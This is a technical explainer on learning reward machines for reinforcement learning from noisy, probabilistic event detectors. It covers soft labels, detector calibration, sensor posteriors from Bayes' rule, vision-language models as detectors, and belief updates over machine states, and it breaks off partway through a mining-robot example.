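# Learning reward machines from probabilistic event detectors

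## Reward machines, event detectors and soft labels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and over many episodes it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but in many ordinary tasks it also depends on what happened earlier. For example, an agent may earn a reward for walking into an office only if it picked up coffee on the way, and its current position doesn't show whether it did.

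A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that takes events as input, changes state as they occur and outputs rewards. Its state keeps a record of past events, so the reward can depend on the history. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use these machines to show agents the structure of the reward function, which most agents can only query as a black box. They find that agents with access to this structure learn from fewer samples.

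A reward machine relies on a detector to report events. Most of the literature assumes this detector never errs, but real detectors are cameras, range sensors and trained classifiers, which miss some events and report others that never happened. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) points out that earlier frameworks traditionally ignored this uncertainty. Many detectors output a probability for each event. Learning a reward machine from probabilistic detectors means inferring an unknown machine from experience while using those probabilities as evidence, instead of first rounding each one to true or false.

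### The machine and the Coffee task

A *proposition* is a yes-or-no statement about the current step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". Write $P$ for the finite set of propositions that matter to a task. A *labelling function* maps each step of the environment (the state before, the action, the state after) to the set of propositions true at that step, and this set is the step's *label*. In the form that Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use, a reward machine over $P$ consists of:

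- a finite set of states $U$, including an initial state $u_0$, an accepting state $u_A$ for success and a rejecting state $u_R$ for failure beyond repair;
- a transition function $\delta^u : U \times 2^{P} \to U$, which gives the next state from the current state and the label ($2^{P}$ is the set of all possible labels);
- a reward function $\delta^r : U \times U \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives the reward for moving from one state to another.

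Toro Icarte and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the machine can output a whole reward function at each step instead of a number. The narrower form suits tasks that end in success or failure. Under either definition, the agent tracks both the environment state and the machine state. Together these determine the reward, so ordinary learning algorithms work again. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it cannot represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how often the agent has visited a cell.

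Researchers in this area keep returning to one small example, the Coffee task in OfficeWorld. OfficeWorld is a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. A few cells carry marks: coffee machines, a mail room, an office, four locations named A to D, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. As Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, state the task, the agent must go to a coffee machine and then to the office while avoiding the decorations. Success earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The machine has four states, and these are its transitions:

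| Current state | Label at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | coffee, without office or decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee and office, without decoration | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee) | office, without decoration | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | $u_R$ | 0 |

Any other label leaves the state unchanged. The second row handles maps where a coffee machine and the office share a cell.

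An agent starts at column 4, row 6, steps left onto a coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice into the office. Counting the starting cell, its labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The reward machine begins in $u_0$ and stays there on the first, empty label. The label {coffee} moves it to $u_1$, where it stays for two empty labels. Then {office} moves it to $u_A$, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The full run is $u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_A$, which is one entry longer than the trace because it includes the state before the first label. If the agent had walked straight to the office, it would have ended in the same cell, but the machine would still be in $u_0$ and the agent would have received no reward.

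### Learning a machine from error-free traces

Sometimes a designer can write the machine by hand, but often nobody can, and the agent has to infer it from its own episodes. Each episode has a *trace*, which is the sequence of its labels, and an *outcome*, which is whether it reached the goal, failed permanently or remained incomplete. A machine fits an episode if the trace takes it to $u_A$ when the episode reached the goal, to $u_R$ when the episode failed, and to some other state when the episode was incomplete. Learning from error-free traces means finding a machine, as small as possible, that fits every episode. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly stricter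 one, in which the machine's rewards must match the observed rewards at every step.

The learner must find a small machine because one with enough states could store each observed trace as its own branch, fit the data perfectly and be useless on the next episode. Xu and colleagues compare this requirement to Occam's razor, and their proof that the learner converges to an optimal policy depends on it. The requirement also makes the search hard, because deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Xu and colleagues write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a $k$-state machine fits the data, give it to a SAT solver (a program that searches for such solutions), and raise $k$ from 1 until the solver succeeds. Meanwhile the agent keeps acting with its current machine, and an episode that contradicts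 the machine triggers a new search.

A single false detection can make this scheme fail. Suppose a second agent starts in the same cell as the first, steps sideways onto an unmarked cell, steps back, and goes down twice into the office, where the time limit ends the episode. It never had coffee, so its true labels are {}, {}, {}, {}, {office}, the Coffee machine stays in $u_0$, and the outcome is incomplete. If the detector wrongly reports coffee at the second label, the recorded trace becomes {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, which takes the correct machine to $u_A$. This contradicts the incomplete outcome, so a learner that must fit every episode will discard the correct machine. No deterministic machine can fit both agents' episodes, because the first agent succeeded with the same recorded trace, and a deterministic machine always ends in the same state on the same labels.

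Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe a similar case on an office floor of ten cells. When their detector's probabilities are rounded at 0.5, the resulting labels place an obstacle on the coffee cell and offices on three cells, only one of which is a real office. An agent that carries coffee to the real office earns a reward of 1. But given the rounded labels, the correct machine enters its failure state at the coffee cell and outputs 0 from then on. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no reward machine can reproduce the task's rewards from these labels.

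If a false trace does not contradict a genuine one, the learner can fit it by adding states. This is arguably worse than a contradiction, because the search then succeeds and returns a machine that encodes the sensor's mistakes.

### Soft labels and what rounding discards

The labels so far are *hard labels*. For example, {coffee} means that the agent is at a coffee machine and that no other proposition holds. A *soft label*, which Parac and colleagues call a noisy label, gives a probability for each proposition, for example {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.01}. A probability as low as 0.65 can come from an accurate sensor. In their worked example, the sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells hold a coffee machine, so Bayes' rule leaves considerable doubt about any single detection.

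A *soft trace* is the sequence of soft labels from one episode. For an agent that starts next to the coffee machine and steps onto it, Parac and colleagues compute

{coffee: 0.0002, office: 0.0001}, {coffee: 0.6513, office: 0.0001}.

A *grounded trace* is one sequence of hard labels that the soft trace allows. With two propositions and two steps, there are 16 of them. If the propositions are independent, the trace {}, {coffee} has probability 0.651 and the trace {}, {} has probability 0.349. The other fourteen have a combined probability of about 0.0004. The number of grounded traces grows fast, and eight propositions over five steps already allow $2^{40}$, about a trillion.

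*Thresholding* reduces a soft trace to a single grounded trace by treating a proposition as true when its probability exceeds a fixed value. At a threshold of 0.5, the soft trace above becomes {}, {coffee}. At 0.7, it becomes {}, {}. With the lower threshold, the learner can't distinguish a detection with probability 0.65 from one with probability 0.99, although the first is wrong about a third of the time. Thresholding also discards low probabilities, even when together they make an event likely. Suppose the agent crosses three different cells, each with an independent probability of 0.3 of holding a coffee machine. Thresholding at 0.5 records no coffee in any of them, yet the probability that the agent found at least one machine is $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$.

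The outcome, by contrast, usually stays certain. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, which they consider reasonable when a person or other supervisor judges the task. This assumption matters because a known outcome can settle a doubtful label. If an episode succeeded and the candidate machine requires coffee, a reading of 0.65 for coffee was probably genuine. Thresholding at 0.7 discards that reading, so the learner can't reconsider it.

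All of this assumes that the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that events to which it gives probability $p$ occur in a fraction $p$ of cases. Out of 200 steps with a coffee probability of 0.65, for example, the agent should be at a coffee machine in about 130. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that numbers between 0 and 1 are not probabilities until they have this property. Many classifiers end in the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw scores and divides each exponential by their sum. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that the results obey the axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to match observed frequencies. *h-calibration* (2025) cites evidence that modern neural networks, though accurate, tend to be overconfident. An overconfident detector might output 0.95 on those same 200 steps, and a learner that treated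 this as the true probability would trust about 70 false detections.

Much of the work on classifiers checks only what *h-calibration* calls confidence calibration, which concerns the probability of the top-ranked class. A learner of reward machines also needs the low probabilities to be right, as the three cells at 0.3 show. Even a calibrated detector can be uninformative. On a map with 2 coffee machines in 108 cells, a detector that output 0.019 at every step would be calibrated if the agent visited all cells equally often, but it would give the learner no information about where the coffee is.

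### Random rewards and random transitions

Two similar-sounding lines of work address different problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) deals with random rewards. A stochastic reward machine changes state deterministically but outputs a probability distribution over rewards, for example because a load of ore sells for anything from 0.8 to 1.2. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2022) deals with random transitions, so the same state and label can lead to different next states. An earlier version of that work, *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a coffee machine that malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee,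 which earns no reward at the office.

Both lines of work assume that the labels are correct. With uncertain labels, the true machine is deterministic and the uncertainty is about which events occurred. All three cases can produce similar data. For example, if a log shows coffee, then the office, then no reward, the coffee detection may have been false, the coffee may have been weak, or a random reward may have come out at zero. One such episode isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the choice between them depends on the learner's assumptions.

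### Whether probabilities find the true machine

In principle, calibrated probabilities should recover the true machine at least as well as rounded ones, since a learner that has the soft labels could round them itself. In practice the advantage is less certain. The probabilities may be miscalibrated, a long episode has too many grounded traces to list, and a detector that outputs only values near 0 or 1 makes soft and hard labels nearly the same. Tolerance for unexplained episodes can also confound the comparison, because a learner can keep hard labels and still tolerate some episodes that its machine fails to explain. The method of Parac and colleagues uses probabilities and also tolerates unexplained episodes, so if it beats a strict learner trained on rounded labels, tolerance alone might account for part of the gap.

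The "true machine" may not be unique. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give a slightly different machine for the Coffee task, in which coffee on a decorated cell still counts as coffee. If no cell on the map has two marks, the two machines agree on every possible trace, so no amount of data from that map can distinguish them. Xu and colleagues note that, in general, several machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on label sequences that cannot occur in the environment. Parac and colleagues describe a harder case, a building in which the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. A learner that prefers small reward machines will drop the coffee step and keep only the office. Its machine fits every possible episode in that building but would be wrong in one with a route to the office that avoids the coffee machine.

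The agent's reward is a separate measure. An agent can earn full reward with a wrong machine if the learner never discovers the rule about decorations but the agent's usual route happens to avoid them. An agent with exactly the right machine can also earn very little if false detections cause it to misjudge which state the machine is in.

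## Turning detector outputs into event probabilities

A soft label needs a probability for each proposition, but few detectors supply one that a learner can use directly. A simple sensor outputs only yes or no, and a neural classifier's scores may be miscalibrated. Converting either output into a probability requires knowing how often the detector errs and how common the event is.

### A sensor with known error rates

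Parac and colleagues give the agent one yes-or-no sensor per proposition. The sensor's *sensitivity* $a$ is the probability that it fires when the proposition holds. Its *specificity* $b$ is the probability that it stays silent when the proposition does not hold. Let $\pi$ be the *prior*, meaning the probability that the proposition holds before the agent looks at the sensor. Bayes' rule then gives the *detection posterior*, the probability that the event occurred given that the sensor fired:

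$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{fires})=\frac{a\pi}{a\pi+(1-b)(1-\pi)}.$$

The coffee reading of 0.65 comes from this formula, with both rates at 0.99 and a prior of 2/108. To see why it is so low, suppose the agent spends 10,800 steps spread evenly over the 108 cells. It is at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor fires on 198. The sensor also fires by mistake on 106 of the other 10,600 steps, so only 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%, are correct. Silence is far more reliable, since the agent is at a coffee machine on only 2 of the 10,496 steps when the sensor doesn't fire.

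Odds make the same calculation easier to follow. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When a sensor fires, it multiplies these odds by $a/(1-b)$, here 99. For coffee, prior odds of 2 to 106 become about 1.87 to 1. The office occupies one cell, so its prior odds are 1 to 107. When a sensor of the same quality fires for the office, it raises the probability only to 0.48. A learner that thresholds these posteriors at 0.5 would never record a visit to the office, even though the sensor is right 99% of the time.

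A sensor's accuracy therefore means little without the prior. For their tests, Parać and colleagues choose the posterior first (0.9, 0.8 or 0.5) and set the sensor's rates to produce it. With two coffee cells in 108, a sensor must be right about 99.8% of the time to give a posterior of 0.9. A sensor that is right 98.1% of the time gives only 0.5.

### Base rates and a changing policy

Parac and colleagues set the prior from how often each proposition occurs in the environment, and in the worked example they count cells. That is correct for an agent that visits all cells equally often, but a trained agent heads for the coffee machine. If the agent is there on one step in five, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of 24.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. A learner that still uses 0.65 will treat about a third of the coffee detections as false when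 only 4% are.

For events that the agent learns to avoid, the error is in the opposite direction, because the old posterior becomes too high. Suppose the agent steps on a decoration on 5% of steps while exploring at random, which gives a detection posterior of 0.84. Once it has learned to walk around the decorations, it steps on one on perhaps 0.1% of steps, and the posterior drops to 0.09. A learner that kept using 0.84 would collect more and more successful episodes in which the agent had apparently stepped on a decoration. These would count as evidence against the correct rule that decorations end the task.

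If the sensor's error rates stay fixed, the agent can re-estimate the prior without any true labels. The sensor fires on a fraction $f=a\pi+(1-b)(1-\pi)$ of steps, so

$$\pi=\frac{f-(1-b)}{a+b-1}.$$

If an agent is at coffee on one step in five, the coffee sensor fires on 20.6% of steps and the formula returns 0.2. When events are rare, the formula is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the agent is at a decoration on one step in a thousand, the decoration sensor fires on about 1.1% of steps, and nearly all of these are false alarms. Overstating the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point would then reduce the estimate to zero.

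The error rates may not stay fixed either, because they are averages over the places the agent has visited. For example, a camera might be right everywhere except at one water cooler, which it always classifies as a coffee machine. If the agent visits all cells equally often during exploration, the camera's specificity is about 0.99, since the cooler is one of 106 cells without coffee. If the trained agent's route then passes the cooler once every ten steps, the camera raises a false alarm on 10% of steps, about ten times the rate measured during exploration.

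### From single events to whole labels

A reward machine changes state according to the whole label, so the learner also needs the probability of each combination of propositions. Parac and colleagues assume that each proposition depends only on its own sensor, and that the propositions are independent of one another given the readings. If $p_l$ is the probability of proposition $l$ at a step, the probability of a full label $L$ is then a product:

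$$P(L)=\prod_{l\in L}p_l\prod_{l\notin L}(1-p_l).$$

If the propositions are assumed independent, with coffee at 0.65, office at 0.01 and decoration at 0.10, the label {coffee} has probability $0.65\times0.99\times0.90\approx0.58$. Under this assumption, eight propositions require only eight probabilities per step, whereas an unrestricted distribution over their 256 combinations would require 255.

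The product formula fails when propositions exclude each other. Suppose a camera-based detector gives an object on a cell a probability of 0.5 of being a coffee machine and 0.5 of being a decoration. If a cell never holds both, the reward machine for the Coffee task should move from $u_0$ to $u_1$ with probability 0.5 and to the rejecting state with probability 0.5. The product formula instead assigns 0.25 each to "both" and "neither", so $u_1$ receives only 0.25. Another 0.25 stays on $u_0$, which is impossible because the object must be one or the other. Each proposition's probability was perfectly calibrated, so the error came entirely from combining them.

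Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, keep the independence assumption for the detector's errors and drop it for the events themselves. They use a prior $P(L\mid u)$ over whole labels, which may depend on the current machine state $u$. Given a reported label $\tilde L$, the probability of a true label $L$ is proportional to

$$P(L\mid u)\prod_{l}P(\tilde L_l\mid L_l),$$

where each factor in the product is the detector's hit, miss, false-alarm or correct-silence rate for one proposition. The prior can rule out impossible combinations, such as an object with a shape but no colour.

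Suppose the only objects on a map are red triangles, the agent is at one on 10% of steps, and the triangle and red detectors both have sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The triangle detector fires and the red detector doesn't. Treating the readings separately gives a 0.68 probability that the agent is at a triangle. With the coupled prior, the two readings are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they cancel and the probability returns to 0.10. A person or a language model has to supply this prior. In tests by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, a language model given the reference machine and a description of the environment reproduced the expert's prior in 119 of 120 runs.

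*FVScore* (2026), which checks generated videos against a written description, avoids joint probabilities because the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of propositions and because uncertainty can compound over many frames. It checks each proposition separately, and for an event that should happen at some point, it keeps the highest confidence from any frame. This takes little computation, but the result is no longer a probability. For the agent that crossed three cells with a coffee probability of 0.3 each, this rule gives 0.3 instead of 0.66.

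### Neural classifiers and calibration

Many detectors are trained classifiers that produce a score for every input. Parac and colleagues trained linear classifiers on observations and true labels from 1,000 random episodes in OfficeWorld. They rated the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events that are detected. The average F1 score was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these detectors, even agents that had the correct reward machine fell short of the best performance, and agents that had to learn it did only slightly worse. F1 scores measure yes-or-no decisions, so two classifiers with the same F1 score can differ widely in calibration.

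Raw scores are unreliable as probabilities for at least two reasons. First, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by pushing its scores closer to 0 and 1. It makes more mistakes on new data, but its scores remain extreme. Second, engineers often balance the training set so that a rare event makes up half the examples. A sensor with both rates at 0.99 has a detection posterior of 0.99 at prior odds of 1 to 1, but only 0.65 on a random OfficeWorld cell, where the event is rarer.

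The usual measure of the problem is *expected calibration error*. It sorts predictions into bins by their probability, and in each bin compares the average prediction $\bar p_k$ with the fraction $\bar y_k$ of cases in which the event really occurred:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert\bar y_k-\bar p_k\rvert,$$

where $n_k$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $k$. For rare events this average can be badly misleading. Take 10,000 steps, with a correct probability near zero on 9,800 of them and a probability of 0.95 on the other 200, of which only 65% are genuine. The error is $0.02\times0.30=0.006$, which looks excellent. Yet the detections, which are what moves the reward machine, are wrong about a third of the time. A learner of reward machines needs the error for each proposition separately, and among detections as well as overall.

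*Temperature scaling* is a standard correction. It replaces the classifier's probability for a proposition, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $\sigma(z/T)$, where $z$ is the classifier's raw score. The engineer chooses a single temperature $T$ to fit held-out labelled examples. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so a learner that thresholds at 0.5 gets the same labels before and after. The correction can help only a learner that uses the probabilities themselves.

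Temperature scaling can also make correct probabilities worse. Turning 0.95 into 0.65 takes a temperature of about 4.8, which also turns 0.02 into 0.31. If the low probabilities were right to begin with, many steps without events would now get substantial event probabilities. In practice, the fitted temperature would be a compromise between correcting the high probabilities and preserving the low ones. A change in policy calls for a different correction, because a new base rate multiplies the odds by a constant, which adds a constant to $z$. Dividing by $T$ can't reproduce that. The correction $\sigma(cz+d)$, with $c$ and $d$ fitted, can handle both overconfidence and a changed base rate, but only if $d$ is updated as the policy changes.

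### Vision-language models as event detectors

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. It can serve as a detector without training on the task, because the designer can describe each proposition in words. Researchers have tried several ways to get probabilities from it.

One way is to read the model's internal scores. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) compares the features of the current image with text descriptions of the sub-goals and with stored examples, then converts the scores into a probability distribution over sub-goals. A separate test then gates the output for unfamiliar images. These probabilities sum to 1, so they aren't yet soft labels. Two propositions that both certainly hold can't both receive a probability near 1, and when none holds, the probabilities still add up to 1.

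Choi, Sharan and colleagues (2025), in *We'll Fix it in Post*, score each proposition separately in each frame of a video. They calibrate the model by mapping its raw confidence to its measured accuracy, then compute the probability that the video satisfies a formula about the order of events. They use this to find and repair faulty segments in generated videos, but the input to that probability computation is essentially a soft trace.

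Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tests this on image questions, on videos sampled at 32 frames, and on questions of visual fact. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, so that 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. For the visual confidence, its training includes a term based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The visual confidence is the relevant one for detecting events, because the reward machine tracks their order.

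There is evidence that VL-Calibration training doesn't make a model's stated confidence depend more on its own description and reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of what a model writes before it states its confidence, and measured the change in the distribution of confidence scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the visual confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model, the divergence was at most 0.1 in roughly 64–73% of cases. After training, the share rose to 70–79%, so the confidence depended even less on what the model had written. Such confidence scores can match the average accuracy and still be of little use for telling good detections from bad ones.

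Parac, Ardon and colleagues ask the model Gemma-4-31B at which steps of an episode each proposition holds, rather than relying on confidence scores. They compare its answers with true labels on a small set of episodes to measure a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each proposition. Their detector is again a yes-or-no sensor, here implemented with a large neural network.

The agents in their experiments were given expert-written reward machines, so the results concern reward, not whether a machine can be recovered. In a simulated robot task of opening a drawer and a window, the success rate was 0.59 when the agent treated the detector's labels as correct. It was 0.49 with a probability distribution over machine states but no structural prior, and 0.98 with the full method, which includes the coupled prior. True labels also gave 0.98. In a task that required closing and locking both,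 the rates were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.53, against 0.97 with true labels. That task depends on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which the model labels least reliably. In two other domains, the labels were accurate enough that all the variants performed about equally well.

In the middle figures, maintaining probabilities without a good prior brought no improvement over trusting the labels. Changing the policy is also a problem for this method, because its error rates come from previously collected episodes and hold for a new policy only if that policy encounters similar scenes.

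### Estimating the labels of each place

Verginis and colleagues need no base rate for the agent's steps because they assume that each cell's labels never change, so a cell with a coffee machine always has one. They keep a separate probability $q(s,l)$ for every cell $s$ and proposition $l$. Each reading updates this probability by Bayes' rule, and the result is the prior for the next reading. A change of policy affects how many readings a cell receives, but not how each reading should be interpreted.

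With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative readings, the odds become

$$\frac{q_N}{1-q_N}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{a}{1-b}\right)^{N_+}\left(\frac{1-a}{b}\right)^{N_-},$$

where $q_0$ is the initial probability. The order of the readings makes no difference. With both rates at 0.99 and a prior of 2/108, one positive reading gives 0.65 and a second, independent one gives 0.995.

If the sensor fires equally often whether or not the event is present ($a=1-b$), the estimate never changes. Otherwise it converges to the truth, as long as the readings occur in the proportions that the sensor model predicts. This holds even for a sensor that is always wrong, provided that the agent knows it is always wrong. Verginis and colleagues use a more complicated expression, from which they find convergence hard to prove, so they check it by plotting 500 random combinations of error rates in each of four cases.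 The odds form makes the proof direct. When the event is present, the log odds grow on average by $a\ln\frac{a}{1-b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{b}$ per reading, which is positive whenever $a\neq 1-b$. A similar expression shows that they fall on average when the event is absent.

The full algorithm keeps two copies of these estimates. A running copy changes with every reading, and a working copy supplies labels to the learner. Each episode goes as follows:

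1. The agent acts by Q-learning, with a separate table of action values for each state of its current reward machine. It advances the machine with hard labels, which come from thresholding the working copy at 0.5.
2. At every step, new readings update the running copy. In the general form of the algorithm these cover all cells, including those the agent can only see from a distance.
3. If the machine's rewards differ from the observed ones, the agent stores the episode as a counterexample, repeats Xu and colleagues' SAT search on all stored counterexamples, and resets its action values.
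4. The agent compares the two copies by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over cells and propositions. If it reaches a set threshold ($10^{-5}$ in the experiments), the running copy replaces the working copy, and the agent discards the machine, the counterexamples and the action values.

The restart is drastic but hard to avoid, because the stored counterexamples carry labels from the old estimate, and one wrong label can make it impossible to find a reward machine that fits them. Suppose every label on the ten-cell office floor is correct except one, which marks an empty cell beside the office as an obstacle. After collecting coffee and crossing one empty cell, the agent can reach the office through the falsely marked cell or through a real obstacle. Both routes give the labels coffee, nothing, obstacle, office, but only one earns the reward, so no reward machine fits both. Other errors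 are harmless, such as mistaking water for coffee when the task accepts either. Verginis and colleagues cap the number of states and fall back on the last valid machine, so that the solver doesn't keep searching for one that doesn't exist.

Their main theorem has two conditions. After some finite number of episodes, the thresholded labels must equal the true labels in every cell. Each episode must also last at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1)-1$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $|U|$ the number of states in the true machine. If both hold, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, and its machine becomes equivalent to the true one. The result depends mainly on the condition on labels, which means that the noise eventually disappears. The condition on length requires episodes far longer than practical ones. The minimum is 10,239 steps for the ten-cell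 floor and a four-state machine, and more than $10^{33}$ for a 108-cell grid. The experiment on a grid of that size used episodes of at most 2,000 steps.

The experiments cover three settings. In 75 real house layouts, converted to grids, the agent had to visit a bedroom or an office and then a kitchen. In an office grid it had to fetch coffee, then mail, and reach the office without hitting an obstacle. In a crafting grid it followed a five-step recipe. The table shows how many training steps it took for half the runs to earn the full reward, with the average number of restarts in brackets.

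| Sensor model | House layouts | Office grid | Crafting grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | – | 776,000 (1) | 1,435,600 (1) |
| Always wrong | – | 776,000 (1) | 1,242,800 (1) |
| Random rates, 0.1 to 0.9 | 40,100 (3.7) | 818,300 (2.8) | 1,531,200 (3.6) |
| Random rates close to 0.5 | 45,700 (6.6) | 737,600 (5) | 1,825,600 (6.8) |
| Neural network, redrawn each episode | 44,400 (1.6) | – | – |
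| Neural network, drawn once | 48,900 (2.8) | – | – |
| No updating | 189,900 | – | – |

A vaguer sensor causes more restarts but has little consistent effect on training time. Verginis and colleagues explain that the labels settle after roughly 500 updates, while the policy needs tens of thousands of steps or more. Updating clearly helps. Without updating, learning in the houses took about four times as long, excluding 12 layouts on which the solver ran for too long. On a harder house task with rooms to avoid, the version without updating never produced a reward machine.

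These results are limited evidence about imperfect detectors, because in every run Verginis and colleagues simulated the readings from the same error rates that the algorithm used in its updates. The agent therefore always had a correct model of its sensor. They leave sensor models that disagree with the readings to future work. A camera that mistakes the same water cooler for a coffee machine on every visit would violate the model, and repeated visits would make the agent more certain of the wrong label. The comparison with standard methods is also uneven, because ordinary Q-learning and a deep variant that saw the last 200 labels, which both failed on the office and crafting grids, received randomly initialised labels that never improved.

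The method uses probabilities to find the labels, then rounds them to hard labels and infers the machine from those. It works when the agent can gather enough readings of each place to push every probability close to 0 or 1, so that rounding does no harm. The SAT search also limits the size of the machine, since machines with more than seven states took unreasonably long to infer.

Continuous state spaces are harder because an agent with a real-valued position almost never returns to exactly the same state. Verginis and colleagues suggest grouping all states in which the same propositions hold, but the agent would need the true labels to know those groups. A fixed grid can be built without the labels, but large cells mix places with different labels, and small cells receive few visits. Parac and colleagues cite this need to track repeated visits as an obstacle to using the update in continuous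 spaces. WaterWorld, one of their test environments, is also difficult because the coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order keep moving. Events therefore don't belong to fixed places, and readings from earlier visits to a location are of little use for working out what is there now.

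## Tracking a belief over the machine's states

When an agent can't settle a label by going back for more readings, its labels stay soft and it can't be certain which state its reward machine is in. It can instead keep a *machine-state belief*, a probability distribution over those states, and update it at every step. The policy takes this belief as an input alongside the observation. A learner can also judge a candidate machine by comparing the belief at the end of an episode with the outcome.

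### The recursive update

Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability that the machine is in state $u$ after the label at step $t$, and let $P_t(L)$ be the probability that the true label at that step is $L$. The update that Parac and colleagues use is

$$b_t(u)=\sum_{u'\in U}\;\sum_{L\in 2^{P}} b_{t-1}(u')\,P_t(L)\,\mathbf 1[\delta^u(u',L)=u],$$

where the last factor is 1 if label $L$ takes the machine from $u'$ to $u$, and 0 otherwise. In words, the new belief in a state adds up every combination of an old state and a label that leads there, each weighted by its probability. Before the first label, all of the belief is on $u_0$.

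The agent that starts beside the coffee machine and steps onto it has the soft trace {coffee: 0.0002, office: 0.0001}, {coffee: 0.6513, office: 0.0001}, with no chance of a decoration. The first label leaves probability 0.9998 on $u_0$ and moves 0.0002 to $u_1$. After the second, the reward machine is in $u_0$ only if it was already there and there was no coffee, which has probability $0.9998\times0.3487\approx0.3486$. It is in $u_1$, with probability 0.6513, if coffee was really observed at this step or if it was already in $u_1$. The remaining 0.0001 is on $u_A$.

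*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) proves that the belief in a state equals the total probability of all grounded traces that lead there. With eight propositions and five steps, five updates therefore give the same result as summing over about a trillion grounded traces. But the proof assumes that the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its labels. If labels at different steps depend on one another, the updates can still be computed, but the resulting belief can be badly wrong.

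### One probability per edge

As written above, each update goes through all $2^{|P|}$ labels for every machine state, which is over a million labels with twenty propositions. Most of this work is unnecessary, because most differences between labels don't affect a machine's transitions. The Coffee machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ whenever the formula "coffee, and not office, and not decoration" holds, regardless of whether the label includes mail or any of the locations A to D. If the propositions are independent, the probability of that formula is a product of three numbers.

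With coffee at 0.65, office at 0.01 and decoration at 0.10, computing one such probability for every edge gives a transition matrix, with rows for the old state and columns for the new one, both in the order $u_0,u_1,u_A,u_R$:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.315&0.579&0.006&0.100\\0&0.891&0.009&0.100\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $T$ sums to 1, because a deterministic machine has exactly one next state for any label. The belief, written as a row vector, is updated by $b_t=b_{t-1}T$.

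Formulas that contain "or" need more care because the alternatives can overlap. Manginas and colleagues use the formula "not fast, and tired or blocked" for a driver, with probabilities of 0.8 for tired, 0.3 for blocked and 0.6 for fast. Adding 0.8 and 0.3 would give more than 1. They compile the formula into a circuit whose alternatives never overlap, then replace each "and" with a multiplication and each "or" with an addition, which gives 0.344. Compilation can take a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and each later evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. *Time to Reason* (2026) follows the same design and compiles only the edge formulas, because including the machine's states in the circuit can be inefficient for large machines. In Parac and colleagues' experiments, the learner may put only one "and" formula between any two states, so they can multiply the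 probabilities without a circuit.

### Repeated readings of the same event

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* uses a mining robot to show the main weakness of the recursive update. The robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Four cells at the right-hand edge of its grid contain gold, and two others contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell gold from pyrite, so it relies on a fixed probability of gold for each cell, which is 0.8 for the four gold cells and 0.6 and 0.3 for the two pyrite cells.

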